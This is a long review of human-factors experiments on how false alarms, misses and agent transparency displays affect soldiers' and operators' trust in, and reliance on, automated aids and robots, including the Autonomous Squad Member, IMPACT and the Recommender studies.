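Chen and Terrence were partly trying to explain a conflict between earlier results. The evidence against Meyer's prediction came from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), which they published as a journal article the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and the students had to work out its limits in their heads. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an aid that was right 60% of the time, with false alarms or misses in the same proportions as in the tank experiment. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

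False alarms reduced compliance, as predicted. Misses did not affect it. After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students with the miss-prone aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds to respond to a failure. The students wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms and wrongly rejected 7% of the true ones.

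But false alarms reduced reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, just as they could with the perfect aid. Yet during silent periods they performed the joystick task significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid, but this difference was not significant.

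Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alarms may be disruptive. False alarms are also more noticeable and annoying than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. Or people may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. Doing so would make sense when an alarm is hard to check, although these students still responded slowly.

False alarms may also have done less harm in the tank because they were easier to check. The buzz gave a direction, and one look could show whether an enemy was present, whereas Dixon's students had to do arithmetic to check theirs.

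Experiments with student pilots even found an advantage in alerts that raise more false alarms than misses. Wickens and Colcombe had 24 student pilots watch for aircraft on a collision course while doing a task like flying. The alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms for half the pilots, and four false alarms for every miss for the other half. The second group detected conflicts far better (a d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89) and flew more accurately. About 70% of the alerts it received were true, a higher share than in the tank. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and they warn against assuming that it would hold where conflicts are rare and most alarms are false.

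### The 70% crossover

The best-known rule in this field comes from Wickens and Dixon, who pooled earlier experiments and found that an alert less than about 70% reliable was worse than no alert at all. Explanations differ. Chen and Terrence write that people often ignore alerts below that level, while Wickens and Colcombe write that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it. The second explanation accounts for the harm better, since an aid that people ignored completely could do little harm beyond distracting them.

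The 70% threshold is hard to apply because reliability combines false alarms and misses in one figure. Both aids in the tank experiment were only 60% reliable, yet students low in attentional control detected enemies about as well with the false-alarm-prone aid as others had with perfect alerts. Reliability also depends on how common targets are, so a useless detector that never sounds is far more than 70% reliable when targets are rare.

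A good detector also doesn't guarantee good results. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid with a d′ of 3, which would be right about 93% of the time if its threshold were neutral and signals and non-signals were equally common. The aid also estimated its certainty in each judgement. People still used it poorly, and they combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. *Leaving money on the table*, the 2025 study of diagnostic aids, found similar inefficiency.

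### Marking houses as tanks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) tested the crossover directly in a larger experiment. It analysed results from 140 students and online workers who searched pictures of grassland for tanks. The display imitated augmented reality, which lays digital images over a person's view, by placing an icon above each suspected tank. Its reliability varied in six steps from 25% to 100%. Half the design used misses (tanks without icons) and half used false alarms (houses with tank icons). Each participant saw only one kind of error and also searched some pictures with no icons.

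False alarms were much more harmful than misses. The aid that gave false alarms marked every tank with an icon, so people could have found every tank by clicking on every icon. Yet they missed more tanks than they did without the aid, even when it made relatively few errors. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with the miss-prone aid, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. The miss-prone aid never made people less accurate than they were unaided, even at 25% reliability. False alarms did the most harm when targets were distant and people could not easily check the icons.

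As false alarms increased, people accepted more of them but missed more of the tanks that the aid had correctly marked, which differs from the usual cry-wolf effect. They also spent less time on each picture. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter of icons made people give up. People using the miss-prone aid searched longer as it got worse and reported more mental fatigue.

Some of the effect could come from the rarity of tanks rather than from the false alarms themselves. Each level of reliability had 36 objects that were marked or should have been. At 25% reliability, the miss-prone condition had 36 tanks, 27 of them without icons, while the false-alarm condition had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. So tanks became rarer as false alarms increased, but not as misses increased. With fewer tanks to click on, people would finish sooner, and they may search less carefully when most of what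 they check turns out to be a house. On patrol, though, false alarms and rare targets usually occur together.

The task also lacked the tank experiment's time limit and second job, so people with the miss-prone aid could make up for its errors by searching longer, which a gunner who is steering a robot cannot do.

### A later test with several robots

Chen and her colleague Michael Barnes returned to the question with RoboLeader, a program that coordinates a team of robots and recommends route changes. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), people managed four ground robots with RoboLeader's help. Its recommendations were prone to either false alarms or misses, and were either 60% or 90% reliable. Chen and Barnes published a fuller account in 2012, reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous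 Systems* (2013).

One of Chen and Barnes's aims was to retest the attentional-control result in a very different simulation. They expected people with low attentional control to save mental effort when information became complex, and so to become complacent about automation. The type of error affected the tasks that required people to scan the display: detecting targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. Attentional control affected how well people handled several tasks at once, especially the secondary tasks of communicating and monitoring gauges. When Chen and colleagues summarise these results, they describe the two effects separately and do not repeat the 2008 conclusion that people with low and high attentional control suffer more from different types of error. They call the combined effects of agent error, task and individual differences "complex".

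### Setting the threshold

If an alarm were the final decision, signal detection theory would give the best threshold. The alarm should sound when the evidence favours a target by more than

(empty places ÷ targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

For the detector that scans 1,000 places containing 10 targets, the high threshold is best if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle threshold if it is 99 times as bad, and the low threshold if it is about 730 times as bad. A missed enemy can kill a crew, so a low threshold may seem like the obvious choice.

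But an alarm helps only if the gunner acts on it. The detector finds 8.4 targets at the middle threshold, compared with 5.0 at the high one. A gunner who finds nothing without the aid and ignores more than 41% of the alarms at the middle threshold will find fewer targets than one who answers every alarm at the high threshold. A gunner could plausibly ignore that many when 95% of alarms are false. In the tank experiment, where more than half of the alarms were true, people still failed to detect 34% of the enemies that the false-alarm-prone aid signalled.

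The experiments support a low alert threshold when people can check an alarm at a glance and most alarms are true. When checking takes thought, or the target is too far away to see clearly, false alarms do more harm and the threshold should be higher. A higher threshold only works if the gunner has time to search for the targets the aid misses, which is a reason not to have that gunner steer a robot as well. None of these experiments made targets as rare as they are on a real patrol. In the tank simulation, an enemy was present on half of the occasions the researchers counted.

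Graded alerts, which give one signal for a probable target and another for a possible one, are meant to avoid a choice between more false alarms and more missed targets. Wickens and Colcombe tested a graded alert with student pilots by adding a middle level of warning for near misses. The added level brought no general benefit, and in one of the two experiments the pilots flew less accurately with it.

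Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors under development would let users adjust the alert threshold. Soldiers afraid of missing an enemy may lower it so far that false alarms make them worse at finding real enemies. They may not notice, since participants trusted the two kinds of aid about equally despite performing much worse with one of them. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far users can lower the threshold, training them in its effects, or both.

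## What the Autonomous Squad Member should show its squad

A gunner learns little from a target-recognition alert beyond where to look. Soldiers walking beside a robot that chooses its own route need to know more, such as where it is going, why it has stopped and whether its battery will last. The Autonomous Squad Member project studied how much of this information the robot's display should show. The project, one of seven in the US Department of Defense's Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, aimed to make possible patrols like the one with the mortar warning that Boyce and colleagues imagined.

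The Autonomous Squad Member is a small robot that carries supplies to a rally point alongside a squad on foot. The project's experiments used only a simulated version. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes how the robot decides what to do. It weighs competing aims, such as finishing the mission and staying able to carry out later ones, against what it senses of the ground, its resources, the results of its past actions and what the squad seems to be doing. It then picks an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts the resources it will use. Soldiers who see only the robot's movements may not be able to tell a sensible detour from a mistake.

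### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model to sort what such a robot could show. They based it on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three steps: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. Each level of the model supplies information about the agent for one of these steps. The table gives examples from the display that Boyce and colleagues used in 2015 and from a later redesign.

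| Level | What it covers | 2015 display | Later display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's status, goals and plans | A yellow icon for a half-strength battery | The robot's location, current goal and resource levels |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the limits it plans around | A red zone where jamming could cut communications | The main motive for its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | A second set of icons for resource levels at the end of the route, and fading to mark uncertain hazards | Predicted resource use and arrival time, with a halo around uncertain items |

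In Endsley's theory, each step builds on the one before. Chen and Procci's group did not think a display had to work this way. Someone short of time might need only the robot's plan and its likely outcome, not the reasons.

They also warned against expecting transparency to raise trust. The group wanted calibrated trust, so a person who learns from a display that a robot is unreliable should trust it less. They expected transparency to add to workload, since there is more to read, and suggested reducing this by having the machine do the calculations and by combining information into simple graphics.

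Uncertainty is especially hard to display because people misread probabilities. As Chen and colleagues note, a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, but expressed as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using graphics or ranges instead of single numbers. They also suggest describing outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. The robot does show uncertainty graphically, with faded icons and halos, but these lose a lot of detail. A soldier can tell from a halo that the robot is unsure about a hazard, but not whether it is wrong about such hazards one time in three or one time in 30.

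### Adding a channel from soldier to robot

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) notes that in the original model, information flows only from the agent to the person. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review added a flow from the person to the agent and called the result the dynamic SAT model. In this version, the person can correct the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions, and a change to any one of these alters the others.

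Suppose the robot's display shows that it chose a route to satisfy three constraints. A soldier who has read an intelligence report knows that one of them no longer matters and tells the robot to ignore it. The robot then finds a different route and predicts a different arrival time. Without the level 2 information, the soldier might never have realised that the first route was a poor one. The robot also has to show its assumptions about the squad so that soldiers can correct them. The redesigned display did this in part, by showing the robot's assessment of what its teammates were doing, and the researchers planned to add controls for changing the robot's priorities.

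Information overload had caused trouble in the laboratory's experiments with the route-planning program RoboLeader. Chen and colleagues hoped that two-way communication would also prevent this, because people could ask for what they needed. But people may not ask. In a 2003 experiment by Fong and co-workers, participants guided a robot through a congested area, and they and the robot could ask each other questions. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any, because they thought they could judge its state from its performance.

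### Forty-five students and three displays

The 2015 experiment by Boyce and colleagues used the one-way model. Each of the 45 students watched a vehicle icon follow a fixed path across a map. Fifteen saw only icons for the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications. Another 15 also saw coloured zones marking where shelling, jamming or rough ground might harm the robot and where conditions would help it. The remaining 15 saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty.

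The students could not steer the robot or overrule it. They watched six scenarios, always in the same order, and answered eight questions about the robot three times in each. The experiment therefore measured how well people could follow a display and how they felt about the robot. It could not measure whether people wrongly accepted or rejected the robot's advice, because the robot never gave them any.

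The table shows average trust on the 11-item version of the Jian scale, where totals can range from 11 to 77.

| What the display showed | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Trust rose only in the group with status and zones. The overall result was significant, but no two groups differed significantly from each other. The group with the fullest display also began about four points above the group with status and zones, and the two finished within a point of each other. With 15 people per group and scores that vary this much, that starting gap could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives little reason to think that showing predictions and uncertainty lowers trust.

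Boyce and colleagues had predicted that each added level would raise trust, even though two of them, Boyce and Chen, had helped write the 2014 report that warned against expecting this. The results give some support to a weaker claim, that people trust a robot more when they see more than its status. On a third questionnaire, which asked separately about gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying out actions, the status-only group gave the lowest average ratings for all four.

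The results for situation awareness depend on which questions are counted. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, students who saw only the status icons scored 31%, compared with 86% for those who also saw zones and 79% for those with the fullest display. The status-only display did not contain the answer, so Boyce and colleagues judged such questions unfair to that group and left them out of the main comparison. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed significantly when the four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but the averages are too close for this to be evidence that awareness improved as the display showed more.

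The students made little use of the predictions. When asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students who saw the fullest display named the current-status icons. None named the predicted-status icons or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people given a lot of information relied on the most basic parts of it, and that the two sets of icons may have looked too similar. A simpler explanation may be that none of the eight questions was about what would happen next, so the students had no reason to look at the predictions.

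This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that the fuller displays did not significantly increase workload, because participants may have ignored the extra row of icons, which takes less effort than reading it.

Boyce and colleagues say their results are best treated as a pilot study. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a short conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, is less cautious. It reports that people given more transparency information trusted the robot more, and that such displays are effective for calibrating trust. Final trust scores were higher with both fuller displays than with the status-only display, but the experiment doesn't show how much trust the robot deserved.

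In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues had people supervise a robot in simulated city streets and gave them one of three levels of information. They concluded that the added information helped people calibrate their trust without excess workload, but did not improve their situation awareness.

### Sixty participants and four displays

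The next experiments favoured predictions more clearly. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, had people follow the robot and its squad along a simulated route with obstacles, using four versions of the display. People trusted the robot more and had the best situation awareness when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as planned actions and the reasons for them. Workload did not differ between displays.

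Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, gave 60 participants a second job. They watched a virtual environment for threats while also keeping track of the robot, and answered questions about it. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review describes what appears to be this experiment in more detail. Each person used all four displays, in an order that varied from person to person:

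- status, goals and surroundings (level 1);
- the same, plus the main motive for the robot's actions (levels 1 and 2);
- the same, plus predictions (levels 1 to 3 without uncertainty);
- the same, plus uncertainty (the full model).

People trusted the robot most with the third display, significantly more than with either of the simpler ones. The choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust scores (η² = 0.097). With predictions, people also understood the robot's reasoning better than with levels 1 and 2 alone, and they were better at foreseeing its future state. These effects were smaller, at about 6% to 7% of the variation. Adding uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. Neither awareness of the robot's current state nor workload differed between displays.

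The improvement in foreseeing what the robot would do came partly from reading the forecast on the display, since the questions asked about the future. The improvement in understanding its reasoning is more interesting because the display with levels 1 and 2 already included the robot's motive, yet people understood the reasoning better once they could also see what the robot expected to happen. A prediction may make a motive easier to grasp. If the display shows that the robot is trying to save time, and also that its route will get it to the rally point early but use a lot of battery power, its choice becomes clearer.

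Each display added to the one before, so the experiment could not test whether people need the reasons. Chen and Procci's group had suggested that a plan and its predicted outcome might be enough when time is short. Testing that would require a display with levels 1 and 3 but not level 2.

### Why the results changed after 2015

One likely reason is that the later experiment had more statistical power. In the 2015 experiment, trust scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, the difference between two groups of 15 must be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. If 60 people each rate both displays, and their two ratings are moderately correlated (r = 0.5), a difference of less than 4 points is enough. The largest change within any group in 2015 was 3.5 points, so the earlier experiment could easily have missed an effect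 that the later one would find.

A drawback of letting everyone use every display is that people who have used one with predictions will notice when the next one lacks them, and may rate it lower for that reason. They may also guess what the researchers are studying. Squads in the field would probably have only one display, with nothing to compare it to, so the difference in trust between displays could be smaller.

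The displays had also changed. The fullest display in 2015 added predictions and uncertainty together, so it corresponds to the fourth display in the later experiment, not to the third, which scored best. For the later experiment, researchers had replaced the duplicate icons with a compact panel of symbols that they had tested on users. They had also moved some information between levels. Hazards on the map belonged to level 2 in 2015, but the robot's view of its surroundings belonged to level 1 in the later display, so the simplest version already included the information that seemed to raise trust in 2015. The results can therefore differ on which numbered level helps, even if both experiments show that some added information does.

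Some of the later questions were about the robot's future, which also gave people a reason to look at predictions. People seem to benefit from information that their task requires. That fits the general pattern better than the idea that predictions inherently raise or lower trust.

Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, note that participants in the 2016 experiment rated the robot as more trustworthy and more human-like when it conveyed predictions and uncertainty, even though its reliability had not changed. If the robot was equally reliable with every display, it warranted the same level of trust with each, so people might have trusted it too little with the simple displays or too much with the detailed ones. A polished forecast could make a poor robot look competent, and researchers who only had people watch and rate the robot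 would count the higher trust as a success.

Extra information can also have drawbacks. The 2018 review cites work by Helldin and co-workers on an automated target classifier. Showing the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors improved both trust and the number of correct classifications, but people took longer to decide and reported more workload. Unlike participants watching the squad robot, they had to use the information to make decisions.

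### After the robot makes a mistake

Most research on transparency had used agents that never made mistakes. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020; published online in 2019) tested what happens when the squad robot gets something wrong. Participants watched simulated soldiers and the robot move through a training course while also looking out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot sometimes misunderstood a situation and did the wrong thing.

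The experiment varied the robot's reliability and transparency. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the display always gave the robot's actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. In some trials it also gave the underlying logic of the robot's decisions. Every condition therefore included some explanation.

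After seeing an error, participants rated the robot's reliability lower and expected it to be less reliable in future, whichever display they had. Their ratings recovered slowly as long as the robot made no further mistakes, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less and found it less likeable, intelligent and safe. More transparency raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information. Neither errors nor transparency affected workload, situation awareness or how well people detected targets.

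Wright, Chen and Lakhmani call the effect of errors on expected reliability "profound and lasting". That need not mean people overreacted. Imagine a sensible observer who begins with as much confidence as if the robot had already acted correctly nine times out of ten. After each new event, the observer's estimate of its reliability is

(9 + correct actions seen) ÷ (10 + events seen).

The table compares a robot that makes no mistakes with one whose only mistake comes at the first event. The numbers are illustrative.

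| Events seen | No mistakes | One mistake, at the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 93% | 87% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 97% | 93% |

It takes nine faultless events to make up for one mistake, and the estimates for the two robots still differ after 20 events. The observer should also be less sure of the estimate for the robot that erred, because a mixed record fits a wider range of true reliabilities than a perfect one. A well-calibrated observer would therefore regain trust slowly and keep some doubt. Ratings would show overreaction if they fell further, or recovered more slowly, than the robot's record justified.

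This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Dzindolet's experiments, because the explanations were of different kinds. Dzindolet's students kept trusting a detector after visible errors if they knew why it might err, but they had learned of a general weakness that could excuse a mistake. The squad robot's display showed the reasoning behind each action, so when an action was wrong, a closer view of that reasoning could confirm that the robot had misunderstood. By the SAT model's standard, trust should fall in that case.

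A better test of transparency would be whether it helps people recognise a mistake before it does harm. This experiment was poorly suited to that because the soldiers on screen always did the right thing, so participants could spot the robot's errors by comparing it with the soldiers, without reading the display. The errors also had no consequences for the participants, who were watching the squad from outside. A soldier the robot had led towards danger might react more strongly, or might have to keep using it because nothing else could carry the supplies.

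### A robot that asks whether it is right

The later study by Wright and colleagues tested two-way communication. Its 32 participants watched a road beside a building while a simulated robot searched inside. They reported people and vehicles to the robot. New traffic appeared about every 10 seconds in one trial and every 5 seconds in the other. Whenever someone entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly judged who the person was and what they were doing. Participants could confirm its judgement or correct it by choosing from three alternatives.

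For about half the participants, the exchange ended there. For the others, the robot reviewed each answer and said whether it agreed. These replies did not affect how accurately people answered its questions. But when traffic was heavy, people who received them took 6.0 seconds on average to identify someone dangerous, compared with 4.0 seconds for people who did not (p = 0.022). They also correctly identified fewer of the people in the area overall (59% compared with 73%), though this difference was not significant. The amount of traffic generally mattered more than how the robot communicated.

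The experiment provides some evidence about the burden that conversation places on a busy soldier, but almost none about its benefits. Both groups had two-way communication, so there was no one-way display to compare it with. The participants' corrections also changed neither the robot's behaviour nor the outcome of the search, so the experiment could not test the argument for the dynamic SAT model, which is that a soldier's knowledge can improve the robot's plan.

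## Choosing between an agent's recommended plans in IMPACT

People in the squad-robot experiments mostly watched a robot and answered questions about it. In IMPACT, another project in the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, participants made decisions, so researchers could count how often they accepted good and bad advice. IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, and "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe its setting as a coastal military base that one operator defends with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. When something suspicious happens, an agent chooses vehicles and plans their routes. The operator can adjust the plan or pick a different one.

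### An agent that is wrong three times in eight

The experiments used a simplified version of this system. For each mission, the agent offered two plans, labelling its preferred one A. Plan B was better in three out of eight missions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) attributes the agent's errors to outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intent. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which were relevant. Suppose the agent picks the fastest boat, but the operator has received a message that the commander cares most about staying hidden. An operator who can see that the agent chose the boat for its speed has a good reason to switch to plan B.

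Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. In general,

share of right choices = 0.625 × proper use + 0.375 × correct rejection

where proper use is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts, and correct rejection is the share of incorrect ones that they refuse. Nobody can beat 62.5% without some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, whether that comes from the display or from their own planning. But a higher score is not always a sign of better calibration. If a person starts accepting 10 percentage points more of both kinds of recommendation, their score rises by 2.5 points, because correct recommendations are more common. To show that calibration has improved, an experiment has to report both rates.

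### Adding reasons and uncertainty

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, using text and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much weight the agent gave to factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, using transparent wedges, transparent vehicle icons, and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

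In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) reports that adding the reasons raised proper use by 11%, to 87%. Adding uncertainty as well brought it to 89%, which was not a significant further gain. Barnes and colleagues write that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both became less common with the two fuller displays. People were therefore not just accepting more recommendations overall, which makes this the best evidence from IMPACT that transparency improves calibration. The evidence about wrong acceptances is coarse, however, because each person saw only three incorrect recommendations per display, so their correct-rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

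The fuller displays did not increase workload or response time. Trust ratings rose only when the display included uncertainty, but adding uncertainty brought no benefit in the squad-robot experiment with four displays. The kind of uncertainty may explain the difference, since an operator can use a note about fog to identify which part of the plan to question, whereas a soldier can do little with a halo around a hazard.

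### The follow-up with 53 students

In the follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), even the simplest display gave the agent's reasons. The next display added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the fullest one added uncertainty. This improved on the earlier design, which had combined predictions and uncertainty in one level. The notes on uncertainty also gave the assumption the agent had made to deal with it, for example that a search would be short.

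The 53 students made more correct choices as the display showed more information, F(2,104) = 10.31. The amount of information accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores after removing differences between individuals, a large effect for a change of display. Workload stayed the same, but the students took a few seconds longer to respond.

According to Barnes and colleagues, the improvement was "most evident in correct rejections", and proper use followed the same trend. They give no separate statistical test for correct rejections, and Bhaskara notes that the first report of the experiment gave none for proper use either. The significant result is therefore for all choices combined and does not show which kind of error became less common. The claim that uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad plans is plausible but rests on a pattern in the averages.

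Trust ratings did not rise significantly this time, although decisions improved. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes the design and testing of an IMPACT interface, reports that the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though people performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A designer who chose a display based on operators' preferences might have rejected the one that helped them most.

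### The Australian version of the task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and the Defence Science and Technology Group have since run a longer series of experiments on a similar choice. Participants, mostly students, choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each score changes from mission to mission. Weather, traffic and other conditions on a vehicle's route change its scores. A program called the Recommender compares the vehicles on all these factors and names the better one as plan A.

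The Recommender's errors come from its own calculation, which either omits a condition on the route or gets the size of that condition's effect wrong. In an illustrative mission, travel time counts for 80% of the decision. An aircraft would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 28, but a storm on the aircraft's route adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is faster. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it will recommend the aircraft.

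With the low-transparency display, participants see how much weight the Recommender gave each score, but they have to find the storm on the map and do the sum themselves. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs of the Recommender's scores, with a symbol above a bar for each condition it took into account. The aircraft's bar would show 20 minutes with no storm symbol, so participants could spot the error by comparing the graph with the map. If they looked only at the graph, they could be persuaded to choose the wrong vehicle, because the aircraft's short bar would be outlined in green to mark it as the better one.

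Participants in IMPACT had received information that the agent lacked, so they might have doubted the plan before they read its reasons. Participants in the Australian task had no such information and had to look for the mistake.

### More good advice accepted, but little more bad advice rejected

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and others, greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender, less likely to reject its bad advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. The 2024 paper describes a later experiment with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, these students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload and more trust, but their rate of rejecting incorrect advice did not change.

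In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also told about half the students, on every mission, whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had learned that the labels meant 90% and 60%. They sensibly rejected more advice when confidence was lower, but they rejected more good advice as well as more bad. Overall, they did no better than students without the labels. The researchers had hoped that high transparency would help students use the low-confidence warning to find errors, but it did not.

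Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants a Recommender that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and showed them either its final scores or the full calculation behind them. Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and a correct acceptance counted only if they got this judgement right. This makes it harder to score well by agreeing without checking. The correct acceptance rate was 94% with the full calculation and 88% with the final scores alone.

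People usually reject more good advice from a less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared when they were shown the full calculation. People still accepted the more reliable aid's occasional errors. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to reduced checking. Checking less is reasonable when an aid is right nine times out of ten, but people have to read an explanation closely to find an error in it.

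A later experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), separated the explanation from the advice. Some of the 142 students saw no extra information, some saw the final scores and some saw the full calculation. Everyone completed one set of missions with recommendations and another without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without, so they were more accurate than the Recommender even when unaided.

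The students did not make better choices without a recommendation, although some researchers have argued that people would think harder about the information if nobody told them what to choose. The students were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had no recommendation (94% compared with 93%). Extra information improved accuracy significantly only when it came with a recommendation. However, the benefit was not significantly larger with recommendations than without them (p = 0.28 for the interaction), which weakens the case for pairing the two.

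### When mistakes cost more

Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that high stakes would make people try harder and use automation less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants lost more money for errors on some missions than on others. They could check the Recommender's advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a penalty.

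On high-risk missions, people checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload. This supports the first half of Dzindolet's prediction, and at least some of the extra effort went into catching errors. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but people with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and high-risk missions no longer took them extra time.

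Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. They are right if the display gave people information they would otherwise have spent effort working out, and the unchanged accuracy is consistent with that. But the unchanged accuracy also means that people did not use the saved effort to find more errors.

More recently, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of incentive in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. They told 73 students that choosing the wrong vehicle would reduce their bonus, particularly on high-risk missions, but risk did not affect the accuracy of the students' choices or how much information they asked for. The maximum bonus was 30 Australian dollars, so the difference between high and low risk was small both financially and militarily, and neither experiment provides much evidence about decisions in which people could die.

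### Letting operators ask for more

Tatasciore and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would make better use of an explanation they had asked for. In one part of the experiment, students could choose the low- or high-transparency display for each mission. In the same part of a second experiment, with 88 students, every mission started with the low-transparency display, and students could click a button to see the rest. The Recommender was 80% reliable in both experiments.

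Students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it involved no fee or delay. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Those who varied their choice in the first experiment tended to ask for more transparency on missions they had rated as harder. Having the choice did not make students' decisions more accurate than a fixed display did.

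This casts doubt on the hope, behind the two-way version of the SAT model, that people will avoid information overload by asking for what they need. Participants in Fong and co-workers' experiment also asked their robot nothing. A mission's difficulty is also an imperfect guide to when an explanation is needed. A mission can look easy because the Recommender has not accounted for the condition that makes its advice wrong, and an operator who has also missed that condition has no reason to ask for more information.

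### The time cost

In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, students made correct decisions about four seconds faster with the full calculation than with only the final scores, even though the full calculation showed more information. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. Students who saw only a final score had to redo the sum to check it, while those who saw the calculation could compare its parts with the map.

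Gegoff and colleagues attribute their result to the simple symbols on their graphs, and note that other experiments used text or more complicated graphics. That could explain why the 53 students in the IMPACT follow-up took longer, since each increase in transparency gave them more sentences to read. But Mercado and colleagues found no such delay with a display that also included text.

People may decide faster because they check the agent's recommendations more efficiently or because they check them less. In the Australian experiments, high transparency tends to make people both faster and more inclined to agree with the agent, so some of the time saved probably comes from less checking.

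### Better calibration or more acceptance

The table shows how changes in an operator's behaviour would affect their results over 100 missions with an 80% reliable aid. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 13 | 83 |
| Accepts more of all advice | 74 | 11 | 85 |
| Accepts more correct advice only | 74 | 13 | 87 |
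| Also rejects more wrong advice | 74 | 16 | 90 |

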